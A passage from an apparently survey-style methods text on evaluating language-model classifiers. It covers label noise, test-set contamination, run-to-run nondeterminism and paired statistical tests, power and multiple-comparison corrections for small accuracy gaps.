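How finely the labels divide the texts also affects agreement, and can determine whether models appear to match human experts. On the 363 difficult items in the word sense study, pairs of lexicographers chose the same sense 47–59% of the time. When Philippov and colleagues merged similar senses, agreement rose to 69–79%. The frontier models agreed with the lexicographers less than the lexicographers agreed with each other on the original senses, but there was no clear difference on the merged ones.

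### Close scores on easy tests

Two models can score almost the same on a test because most of its items are easy for both. In Guo and colleagues' benchmark, when the models answer directly, Llama 3.1 8B trails GPT-5.2 by 4.1 points on the film reviews in SST-2 but by 15.7 on irony, which is harder. A study that used only SST-2 would have greatly underestimated the gap on irony.

Wrong labels can make even a small gap look smaller than it is. On SST-2, Llama scored 91.2 F1 and GPT-5.2 scored 95.3, which should be close to their accuracies because the classes are nearly balanced. If 3% of the labels were wrong at random, roughly the rate estimated for IMDB, their true accuracies under the formula would be 93.8% and 98.2%. Llama would then make more than three times as many real mistakes as GPT-5.2, although its observed error rate is less than twice as high.

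On AG News, even Cunha and colleagues' linear classifier came within 4 points of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Close scores on that dataset are therefore little evidence of how models compare on tasks where word order and context matter more. The best query routers all scored near 96 and may have been similarly hard to tell apart.

Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions, has similar problems. *RuleChef* (2026) reports over 98% accuracy for a prompted Kimi K2 on 200 questions covering 25 of the 77 labels. The model therefore made about three mistakes, too few to show whether another model is better. Other researchers have criticised some of the labels, but *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) kept the original labels to keep its results comparable with earlier work.

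Newer tests can also have low ceilings. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), where systems judge which stories are most alike, the organisers estimate that each annotator was right 78% of the time. After combining annotations, they expect at most 89% of the final labels to be correct. A perfect model would therefore score about 89% or less, and a model that scored higher would probably be matching some of the annotators' mistakes.

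When a model scores high on a benchmark, some of its remaining errors may still be real mistakes rather than wrong labels. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) relabelled parts of 15 benchmarks that many researchers considered solved. On most of them, label noise accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures, but the models still made real mistakes on the cleaned versions.

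### Test items in the training data

Public test sets can enter a model's training data when developers collect web text, which includes copies of datasets and papers that quote them. Developers also turn public datasets into examples for training models to follow instructions. The training data may include a test item's text alone or with its label, and including the label is more likely to inflate the model's classification score.

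If the training data are available, researchers can search them for test items. Exact searches miss reworded copies, as *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) points out. Translated copies can also raise scores without being detected, according to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025).

Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data, so they look for signs of memorisation. They can ask the model to complete a test item, or check whether it assigns a higher probability to the dataset in its published order than in a shuffled one. But *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) reports that methods that don't search the training data have not detected exposure accurately. A model can also benefit from having seen a test item in training without being able to repeat it word for word.

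There is evidence that models were exposed in training to at least one common classification dataset, AG News. *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023) lists it among the datasets that earlier work had reported as contaminated. This evidence covers only models available at the time and doesn't show how many points they gained from the exposure.

Exposure to test data during training could favour either the small model or the frontier model. Larger models can memorise more of their training data, which would help frontier models. But a small model's developers may have trained it more heavily on public classification sets, and a newer small model may have been trained on a test set that came out after an older commercial model's training ended. Since commercial developers rarely publish their training data, researchers usually can't tell which model had the advantage.

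Corrected labels can partly test for memorisation, because a model that had memorised the old labels should lose points when they change. On the 211 word sense labels that the lexicographers changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5. This is weak evidence, since the items were chosen because GPT-5.5 disagreed with the old labels. Frontier models that played no part in the selection provide better evidence. Their accuracy on these items rose by 65 to 76 points, so they weren't repeating the old labels there. The test can't detect memorisation on items that the lexicographers never reviewed.

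Relabelling existing texts is another partial solution to training-data exposure. The language models in Nakamura and colleagues' study can't have memorised the labels that the three coders produced for it, yet almost all the models agreed with the coders at human-like rates. However, the models may have seen the texts or the original studies' labels.

Newly collected texts would give a cleaner test, but none of these studies compares small and frontier models on old and new texts from the same source. Such a study could collect texts written after both models' training ended and have the same annotators label them alongside a sample of the old ones. If a frontier model led by 6 points on the old texts and 2 on the new ones, either exposure or easier topics in the new sample could explain the difference. The researchers would therefore need to match the two samples by topic, length and mix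 of labels.

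## How much a score moves by chance

One model can outscore another by luck, even when the labels are correct and neither model has seen the texts before. Part of that luck is prediction noise, because a model may label the same text differently on another run. The rest is data noise, because a different sample of test texts would give a different score.

### Prediction noise and data noise

Suppose that, over many runs, a model gives item $i$ the correct label with probability $p_i$. Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a randomly chosen item and run, the variance of the score $s$ is:

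$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \operatorname{Var}_i(p_i) + \operatorname{E}_i[p_i(1-p_i)]$$

This is the law of total variance. The first term, the data variance, measures how much the items differ in difficulty for this model. It is large when the model always gets some items right and always gets others wrong. The second term, the prediction variance, is the average variance between runs on the same item. An item adds the most to this term when the model gets it right in half the runs, and nothing when the model is always right or always wrong.

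The two terms add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's overall accuracy. The standard error of accuracy for one run on $N$ items is therefore $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, regardless of how the variance divides between the two terms.

If a classifier is always right on 88% of texts, always wrong on 8%, and right half the time on the other 4%, its accuracy is 90%, its data variance is 0.08 and its prediction variance is 0.01. With 500 texts, the standard deviation of its score is about 0.4 points across runs on the same texts and 1.3 points across runs on new texts.

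The unstable 4% would mostly be borderline cases. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) labelled each piece of text from police incident logs five times, and explains that repeated runs give the same answer when a model strongly favours one label but can give different answers when it does not.

### A rule for comparing two models

The noise in a gap between two models also depends on whether they find the same items hard. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this for more than 100,000 pairs of models. For each pair, Wang took the difference between the two scores on every question, calculated the standard error of the average difference, and plotted it against accuracy. On most tests, the results lay close to a single curve, whichever two models Wang compared:

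$$\operatorname{SE}(A-B) \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

This is the same as the standard error of a single model's accuracy. To see what it implies, take two models with the same accuracy $p$, whose scores have a correlation of $\rho$ across items:

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = 2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

If the models' mistakes were unrelated, $\rho$ would be 0 and the variance would be $2p(1-p)$. Wang's rule corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

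Where models had answered each question many times, Wang could also separate prediction noise from data noise. Prediction noise was usually the larger of the two in the difference between two models' scores. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. Models of similar ability tend to struggle with the same problems, so subtracting one score from the other largely cancels out differences in difficulty, but not each model's variation between runs.

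Wang mainly uses maths and programming tests (MATH500, HumanEval, CRUXEval and SWE-bench Verified). The rule for total noise should apply reasonably well to short labels, but the finding that prediction noise is larger than data noise probably doesn't. On CRUXEval, which asks models about the behaviour of short programs, data noise became the larger of the two when output was less random, while total noise stayed about the same. Wang also notes that traditional classifiers have little prediction noise because they can give their best prediction directly.

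Some evidence comes from short answers too. Eval-Arena, an earlier project by Wang and others, included multiple-choice tests such as ARC and HellaSwag. According to its description on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, the noise depended little on which two models it compared.

The rule understates the noise when models do little better than random guessing. For such models on the multiple-choice test MMLU, Wang found noise closer to that of two unrelated models, about 1.4 times what the rule gives. The rule can overstate the noise between two versions of the same model, because they may agree on nearly every item. A researcher who has both models' answers can measure the noise directly with a paired test, so the rule is most useful for reading papers that publish only scores.

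### Margins for common test sizes

The table lists 95% half-widths calculated with the rule. A half-width is the distance in points from a score to either end of its 95% interval. Each figure is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. SST-2 has 872 items, and the full AG News test set has 7,600.

| Accuracy | 200 items | 500 items | 872 items | 7,600 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
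| 90% | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 94% | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The figures apply to one model's accuracy and, if Wang's rule holds, to the gap between two models tested on the same items. If the models were tested on different items, the half-width for the gap is about 1.4 times as large.

On one of Hilbig's 500-item tasks, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 3.7 points between two models with about 77% accuracy. A new sample of texts might well change whether a local or a commercial model comes first on some tasks. Chance affects the averages over all 34 tasks much less.

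The table can understate how much a score moves by chance in two situations. One is when the score is F1 on a rare class. Qwen3-8B correctly identified 170 of the 200 sarcastic tweets in iSarcasmEval, so the half-width of its recall was about 5 points, while the half-width of accuracy on the whole set is at most 2.6.

A test set may contain related items, such as several sentences from one speech. If a model misinterprets the speech, it may get all of those sentences wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated sentences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test.

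### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers

Many researchers try to remove prediction noise by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature, $T$, controls how a model turns its score $z_j$ for each possible next token into a probability:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A lower temperature gives more of the probability to the highest-scoring token. At zero, the model always picks that token, so in theory its answer never changes.

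Rounding can change the scores because it can make a sum depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. Suppose the computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, the result rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

Graphics processors (GPUs) add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type and number of GPUs and on the batch size, which is how many requests they process together. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model's two answers to the same question were identical up to a point where the most likely next words were "know" and "have". In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the rest of the answer was different.

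For models that run on a company's servers, the main cause is varying batch size, according to a Thinking Machines Lab paper that Willison (2025) quotes. The servers process different customers' requests together in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the service is.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities change when nothing but the other requests in the batch changes. They ran each set-up 50 times on open-weight models. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The formula for token probabilities explains this. With two possible labels, a small change $\delta$ in the difference between their scores changes the probability $p$ of the first label by about:

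$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

The change is $0.25\delta$ at a probability of 0.5, but only about $0.01\delta$ at 0.99. At temperature zero, rounding can therefore change a one-word label only when two labels are nearly tied. A long chain of reasoning contains many more close choices, and one changed token can affect everything after it.

Fu and colleagues found that the variation grew with batch size but was similar across GPUs and across Gemma 3 models from 0.27 to 12 billion parameters. Rounding therefore doesn't seem to cause more variation in small models, but their answers will change more often if they more frequently give two labels nearly equal probabilities.

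Researchers who run a model themselves can get identical answers across runs, but this usually makes the model slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that keeps the order of calculations fixed whatever the batch size. This mode made the software about 34% slower on average. Customers of a commercial service usually can't control its batch size or hardware.

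### How much answers and scores vary

In an early study, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, ten times on each of eight tasks at temperature zero. On some tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 points. Longer outputs were less stable. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same final answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of two-choice navigation questions, but on only 50% of college maths questions. Llama 3 8B gave identical results every time when Atil and colleagues ran it on their own GPUs without the usual methods for speeding it up.

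Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a standard deviation across these combinations of 9.2 points on AIME'24, which has only 30 maths problems, and 1.0 on MATH500. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviations were 1.9 and 0.9 points. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation on MATH500 was never more than about 0.2 points.

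Scores can be much more stable when the labels are short. Bozzolan et al. (2025), in *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements*, sorted websites by country, topic and whether a government runs them. In the November 2026 version, they used five open-weight models of 20 to 33 billion parameters at temperature zero. Over five runs, the standard deviation of the scores never exceeded 0.8 points.

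However, a model's score can stay stable while its labels change. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at three temperatures. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered with the same letter at least nine times, and the mean and standard deviation of its accuracy.

| Model | Temperature | Consistent answers | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation, in points |
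|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 64.5% | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.7 | 62% | 63.4% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 50% | 61.6% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 98% | 80.5% | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.7 | 96% | 80.5% | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 94% | 80.5% | 0.1 |

At a temperature of 1.0, the 8-billion-parameter model gave inconsistent answers to half the questions, yet its accuracy hardly varied between runs because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right almost cancelled out. This stable accuracy is of little help to a researcher who needs the labels of particular texts. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 also increased the larger model's lead from 16.0 to 18.9 points.

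Scores vary much more in *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test in which models judge whether sentences in 30 languages contain a mistake. Models answer with one word, and each language has 100 deliberately hard sentences. Each model was run three times at its default temperature. Within a language, the best and worst runs typically differed by 22 points of accuracy.

Independent changes on single sentences can't explain a spread that large. Even if every answer were a coin flip, the standard deviation of accuracy would be 5 points, and the best and worst of three runs would differ by about 8.5 points on average. Either many answers changed together, as they might if a service changed between runs, or the spread is on a scale other than accuracy. The benchmark's main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which differences are roughly twice as large.

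### Changes to commercial services

A provider can change a model, or the way it runs, without telling its customers. Fu et al. mention research on detecting services that have switched to a cheaper or less precise version of a model. Bozzolan et al. chose local models partly because companies keep changing how they run their commercial models.

Such a change can affect many items at once, so averaging several runs from the same afternoon won't remove its effect. Researchers can check for changes by resending the same few hundred texts on later dates. If they test one model in March and another in June, they should rerun the first in June too.

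Repeated runs can also make a commercial model look more consistent than it is, because the service might store an earlier answer and return it again. Ten identical answers could then come from a single prediction. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial services for this reason.

### Averaging over several runs

If a researcher runs the model $K$ times on every item and averages the scores, the prediction variance shrinks but the data variance stays the same:

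$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\operatorname{Var}_i(p_i) + \frac{\operatorname{E}_i[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right)$$

How much this helps depends on which kind of noise is larger. Miller considers a model whose chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, which gives a data variance of 1/12 and a prediction variance of 1/6. The table compares this model with the classifier described above, which is undecided on only 4% of texts.

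| Runs per item | Variance left, Miller's example | Variance left, stable classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 94% |
| 4 | 50% | 92% |
| 6 | 44% | 91% |
| Unlimited | 33% | 89% |

Averaging over several answers per problem can help a lot when models write long solutions. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models with around 50% accuracy must differ by 8 points to reach $p < 0.05$ with one answer per problem, but only by 2 to 4 points when enough answers are averaged. More runs help little when a classifier nearly always gives the same text the same label.

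If a model answers with a single token and the researcher can see its probabilities, Miller suggests scoring each item by the probability the model gives to the correct answer. This removes the noise from sampling answers without extra runs. But the resulting score is the model's expected accuracy when it samples its answers, which can differ from its accuracy when it always gives the most probable label.

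### Why a lower temperature may not help

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In the example with a data variance of 1/12, suppose each answer is either true or false. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it is always right on items it previously got right more than half the time and always wrong on the rest. This eliminates the prediction variance but triples the data variance to 1/4.

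The total variance of a single run is 1/4 in both cases, so temperature zero is no worse for a researcher who can do only one run. But it prevents researchers from reducing the noise by averaging several runs.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. If the chance of a correct answer ranges evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions, average accuracy is 67% at the original temperature and 75% at zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature unless researchers want to study the model at the new setting. This exception covers many classification projects, because a team that will label its texts at temperature zero needs to know the accuracy there.

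### What repeated runs leave out

A single run on a random sample of unrelated texts is enough to calculate an error bar for accuracy, because $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$ includes both noise from the choice of texts and noise from the model's answers varying between runs. One run can't show which labels would change on another run, how much of the noise averaging over runs could remove, or how a fine-tuned model would score if it were trained again.

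A few repeated runs can answer the first two questions. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026), for example, classified 428 software issues three times with every combination of model and prompt, then measured how often all three labels agreed and whether accuracy differed between runs. These checks measure only prediction noise. Even if all three runs were identical, the half-width for 428 items at 80% accuracy would still be 3.8 points.

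Researchers sometimes use the variation between runs as their only error bar. Wang criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, for doing this. All the runs use the same items, so the variation between them doesn't show whether those items happen to be easy for one model. A researcher who wants to label one fixed archive has the same problem, because the hand-labelled test set is only a sample of that archive.

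For the stable classifier with 90% accuracy, the half-width estimated from the spread of five runs on 500 texts would typically be about half a point. The true half-width for the average of those runs, including data noise, is 2.5 points, barely less than the 2.6 for a single run. A single run on 1,000 texts would have a half-width of 1.9 points.

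## Testing a difference of a few points

Suppose a small model labels 440 of 500 items correctly and a frontier model labels 450 correctly, so their accuracies are 88% and 90%. To judge whether the frontier model would also lead on new items, a researcher needs to know how often the two models are right on the same items. In this example, the counts are:

| | Frontier model right | Frontier model wrong |
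|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 420 | 20 |
| Small model wrong | 30 | 30 |

Few papers test such differences. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced language model benchmarks, and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers benchmarks of all kinds, so the share for text classification may differ, but there are signs that classification papers also rarely report uncertainty. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) collected scores from 24 papers from 2024 to 2026, most of them on classification, and reports that the papers give no intervals.

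### The unpaired and the paired interval

A researcher who has only the two accuracies can combine their standard errors:

$$\operatorname{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{500} + \frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{500}} \approx 0.0198$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 2 ± 3.9 points. This calculation assumes that each model labeled a separate sample of 500 items, so it allows for one model getting easier items by chance. That can't happen when both models label the same items.

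Miller therefore recommends working with the difference on each item, $D_i = s_{F,i} - s_{S,i}$, where $s$ is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Here $D_i$ is 1 on the 30 items that only the frontier model gets right, −1 on the 20 that only the small model gets right, and 0 on the other 450. The average of $D_i$ is the gap of 2 points, and its variance is:

$$\operatorname{Var}(D) = \operatorname{Var}(s_F) + \operatorname{Var}(s_S) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(s_F, s_S)$$

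The unpaired formula leaves out the last term. The covariance is the share of items both models get right minus the product of their accuracies, or $0.84 - 0.90 \times 0.88 = 0.048$. This gives:

$$\operatorname{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(D)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0900 + 0.1056 - 0.0960}{500}} \approx 0.0141$$

The paired interval is 2 ± 2.8 points, which still includes zero but is 29% narrower than the unpaired interval. Pairing required no extra labels or runs. The two models' scores correlate at 0.49 in this example, very close to the 0.5 implied by Wang's rule.

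### The 50 items that separate the models

An item that both models get right adds the same amount to both scores, and an item that both get wrong adds nothing to either. Only the other 50 items can show which model is more accurate. If the models were equally good, each of these items would be as likely to favour one model as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 50 tosses would split 30 to 20 or more unevenly:

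$$p = 2\sum_{k=30}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\frac{1}{2^{50}} \approx 0.20$$

Equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five, so the 2-point lead is weak evidence that the frontier model is better.

The same two accuracies can give different test results, depending on how much the models' mistakes overlap. In each row of this table, the small model scores 88% and the frontier model 90% on 500 items. The last column gives the number of items needed to reliably detect a true 2-point gap.

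| Only small model right | Only frontier model right | 95% interval, in points | Exact McNemar $p$ | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 2 ± 1.7 | 0.04 | about 780 |
| 20 | 30 | 2 ± 2.8 | 0.20 | about 1,950 |
| 45 | 55 | 2 ± 3.9 | 0.37 | about 3,900 |

In the last row, the models' mistakes are almost unrelated, so a paired test has no advantage over an unpaired one. A reader who sees only "88%" and "90%" can't tell which row applies, so papers should report each model's answers, or at least the two counts.

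McNemar's test has several versions, and the choice between them rarely matters on a test set of this size. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers $p$ from 0.20 to 0.16 in the main example. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, simulated comparisons on 500 items and found that five tests, including a resampling test, all had false-positive rates within about a percentage point of the intended 5%. The exact version and one other were slightly more cautious than the remaining three. Among seven close pairs of models on a public leaderboard, the choice of test changed the conclusion for only one, which had a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 items. For that pair, one version gave $p = 0.049$ and the exact version gave 0.054, which are practically the same amount of evidence.

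Pairing can also correct a comparison in which the models were scored on different items, even when that difference isn't obvious. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a base model gave a readable verdict on only 469 of 750 claims and got 95.3% of those right. A fine-tuned version gave a verdict on all 750 and got 93.2% right, so it seemed 2.1 points worse. On the 469 claims that both models answered, the base model got 447 right and the fine-tuned one 442, with an exact McNemar $p$ of 0.51. The claims the base model failed to answer were also harder for the fine-tuned model, and leaving them out for only the base model had doubled the apparent gap. If unreadable outputs count as errors, the fine-tuned model leads by 33.6 points.

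### How many items a 2-point gap needs

Power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. To be significant at the 5% level, an observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. In 20% of samples, the observed gap will be more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one. The true gap $\delta$ must therefore be at least $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors, which gives the number of items:

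$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \operatorname{Var}(D)}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.0996}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}950$$

A study with 500 items has only about a 29% chance of detecting a true 2-point gap. The smallest gap it would detect 80% of the time is about 4 points.

A small study that finds a significant gap will probably exaggerate it. With 500 items, an observed lead must be about 2.8 points or more to be significant. If the true lead is 2 points, the observed leads that reach significance will average about 3.7 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same general point about low-powered experiments, where unusually large estimates are the most likely to reach significance.

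Real leaderboards also have too few items to detect small gaps reliably. Kotawala compared five open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in pairs on four tests, for 40 comparisons in total. The tests had too few items to detect any of the seven gaps of 2 points or less with 80% power, although one test has more than 10,000 items. They also had too few for four of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points, but enough for every gap above 5 points.

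Researchers planning a study can estimate $\operatorname{Var}(D)$ from a small pilot or from earlier results. General-purpose calculators can lead them to use too few items. Kotawala found that three of five common formulas and tools give the number of items per group for an unpaired comparison. If a user multiplies that number by $1-\rho$ to allow for pairing, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' scores, the result is about half the number needed (about 970 instead of 1,950 in the main example). Miller's sample-size formula does account for pairing, although Kotawala describes it as unpaired. It subtracts the covariance between the models and is the same as the formula above when each model runs once.

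Miller's full formula also accounts for several runs per item. In an example with 198 questions and very unstable answers, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. A classifier whose labels rarely change between runs would gain much less.

### F1 and the paired bootstrap

Accuracy is an average over items, so a researcher can calculate the difference on each item and average the results. F1 doesn't work this way, because the effect of one more false alarm depends on how many true positives, misses and other false alarms there are. Suppose 50 of the 500 items are harmful requests, and the counts divide like this:

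| | Both right | Only small model right | Only frontier model right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, 50 items | 30 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Harmless, 450 items | 390 | 15 | 22 | 23 |

The small model catches 35 harmful requests and the frontier model 38. Their F1 scores on the harmful class are 0.538 and 0.603, so the gap is 6.5 points.

The paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by simulating new test sets. It draws 500 items at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and uses both models' existing answers to those items to calculate their F1 scores and the difference between them. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Drawing separate items for each model would lose the benefit of pairing.

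For these counts, the interval is about 6.5 ± 9.5 points, more than three times as wide as the interval for accuracy. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the 13 harmful requests that only one model catches. Comparing F1 on a rare class therefore requires more items of that class, and adding harmless items helps much less.

The same procedure works for macro F1, but some draws may contain very few or no items of a rare class. The interval then depends heavily on how the program scores an empty class. For accuracy, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary because the formula for the paired standard error gives almost the same answer.

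### Fewer than a few hundred items

The formula for the 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) to assume that the average of many items follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this assumption on simulated test sets of 3 to 100 items in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval for one model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Intervals for paired differences also failed on small sets, and bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow.

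The failure is easiest to see when two models get exactly the same 50 items right. Every difference is zero, so the formula gives an interval of 0 ± 0 points, as if 50 items had proved that the models are equally accurate. The Bonett–Price interval avoids this by adding one imaginary item to each of the two counts on which the models differ. Let $b$ be the number of items that only the frontier model gets right and $c$ the number that only the small model gets right. The adjusted shares are:

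$$\tilde p_F = \frac{b+1}{N+2}, \qquad \tilde p_S = \frac{c+1}{N+2}$$

The 95% interval is then:

$$\tilde p_F - \tilde p_S \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p_F + \tilde p_S - (\tilde p_F - \tilde p_S)^2}{N+2}}$$

For two models with identical results on 50 items, the adjusted interval is 0 ± 5.3 points. On the main example's larger test set of 500 items, the adjustment leaves the half-width unchanged at 2.8 points.

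Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals instead, partly because the same approach works for F1. Later simulations by Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, favour Bonett–Price for paired accuracy. On sets of up to 100 items, it beat the Bayesian paired method in the worst cases and ran much faster. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test for sets of this size and advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. Even with 100 items, no bootstrap method reached its intended coverage on paired right-or-wrong data.

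No statistical test can make up for too little data. If the models differ on only five items and the same model wins all five, the exact McNemar $p$ is 0.06. A $p$ below 0.05 requires at least six such items. In a test set of 50, two models that differ on 10% of items would differ on only about five, so the exact test could seldom find a significant difference.

### Items that share a source

All the calculations so far assume that the items are unrelated, which sentences from the same speech usually aren't. The clustered standard error allows for such links by adding up the deviations within each source before squaring them. With $\bar D$ as the average difference, Miller's version for two models is:

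$$\operatorname{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(D_{i,c} - \bar D)\Big)^2}$$

Suppose four speeches have ten sentences each. Only the frontier model gets four of the 40 sentences right, and the models tie on the rest. The speeches add 2.6 to the sum under the root if those four sentences come from different speeches, but 14.6 if they all come from the same one.

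The design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance, is easier to use for planning. It equals $1 + (m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of items per source and $r$ is the correlation between the differences $D$ on two items from the same source. With ten sentences per speech and $r = 0.1$, the design effect is 1.9, which raises the half-width in the main example from 2.8 to 3.8 points and the number of items needed to detect a 2-point gap from about 1,950 to 3,700.

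Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary when maths problems are generated from shared templates. A single model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. The effect on the gap between two models can be smaller, because the same templates may be hard for both.

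Clustered methods need a reasonable number of sources. Qiu tried resampling whole sources, the bootstrap equivalent of a clustered standard error. The 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and 53% of the time on a programming test with tasks from two software projects. Two sources are too few to measure how much sources vary, so the researcher has to estimate that from a pilot or from earlier models' results.

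What counts as a source also matters. On MMLU-Pro, a test with questions from 14 subjects, Kotawala found that detecting a 6.6-point gap between two models with 80% power required only 432 items if the items were independent, but 13,621 after adjusting for subject, because one model's lead came mostly from certain subjects. That adjustment is right if a new test might cover different subjects, but too strict if every version would keep the same mix. Qiu shows the second case with MATH-500. Treating combinations of subject and difficulty as sources predicted a large increase in noise, but ordinary intervals contained the true score 99% of the time when each new sample kept the same mix. For sentences from speeches, clustering by speech is usually right, because new data would come from new speeches.

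### Many models, tasks and prompts

When two models are equally good, about one test in 20 will still show a significant difference at the 5% level. A researcher who compares two such models on 34 separate tasks, the number in Hilbig's benchmark, has an 83% chance of at least one false positive. Testing several models or prompts adds more comparisons and raises that chance.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection against even one false positive and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest of $m$ $p$-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and counts results as significant until a $p$-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It finds the largest $k$ for which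 the $k$-th smallest $p$-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and counts the results with the $k$ smallest $p$-values as significant.

Suppose a researcher compares two models on four tasks:

| $p$-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 |
| 0.200 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

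One difference is significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and three under Benjamini–Hochberg. A study that makes a strong claim about each task should use Holm. Benjamini–Hochberg is more suitable for finding tasks to examine further.

These corrections make small gaps even harder to detect. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number of items needed. When several comparisons use the same items, their results are correlated, and Holm's method is stricter than necessary. Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method for this situation, with at least 30 items. It accounts for the correlation by resampling the items for all comparisons together.

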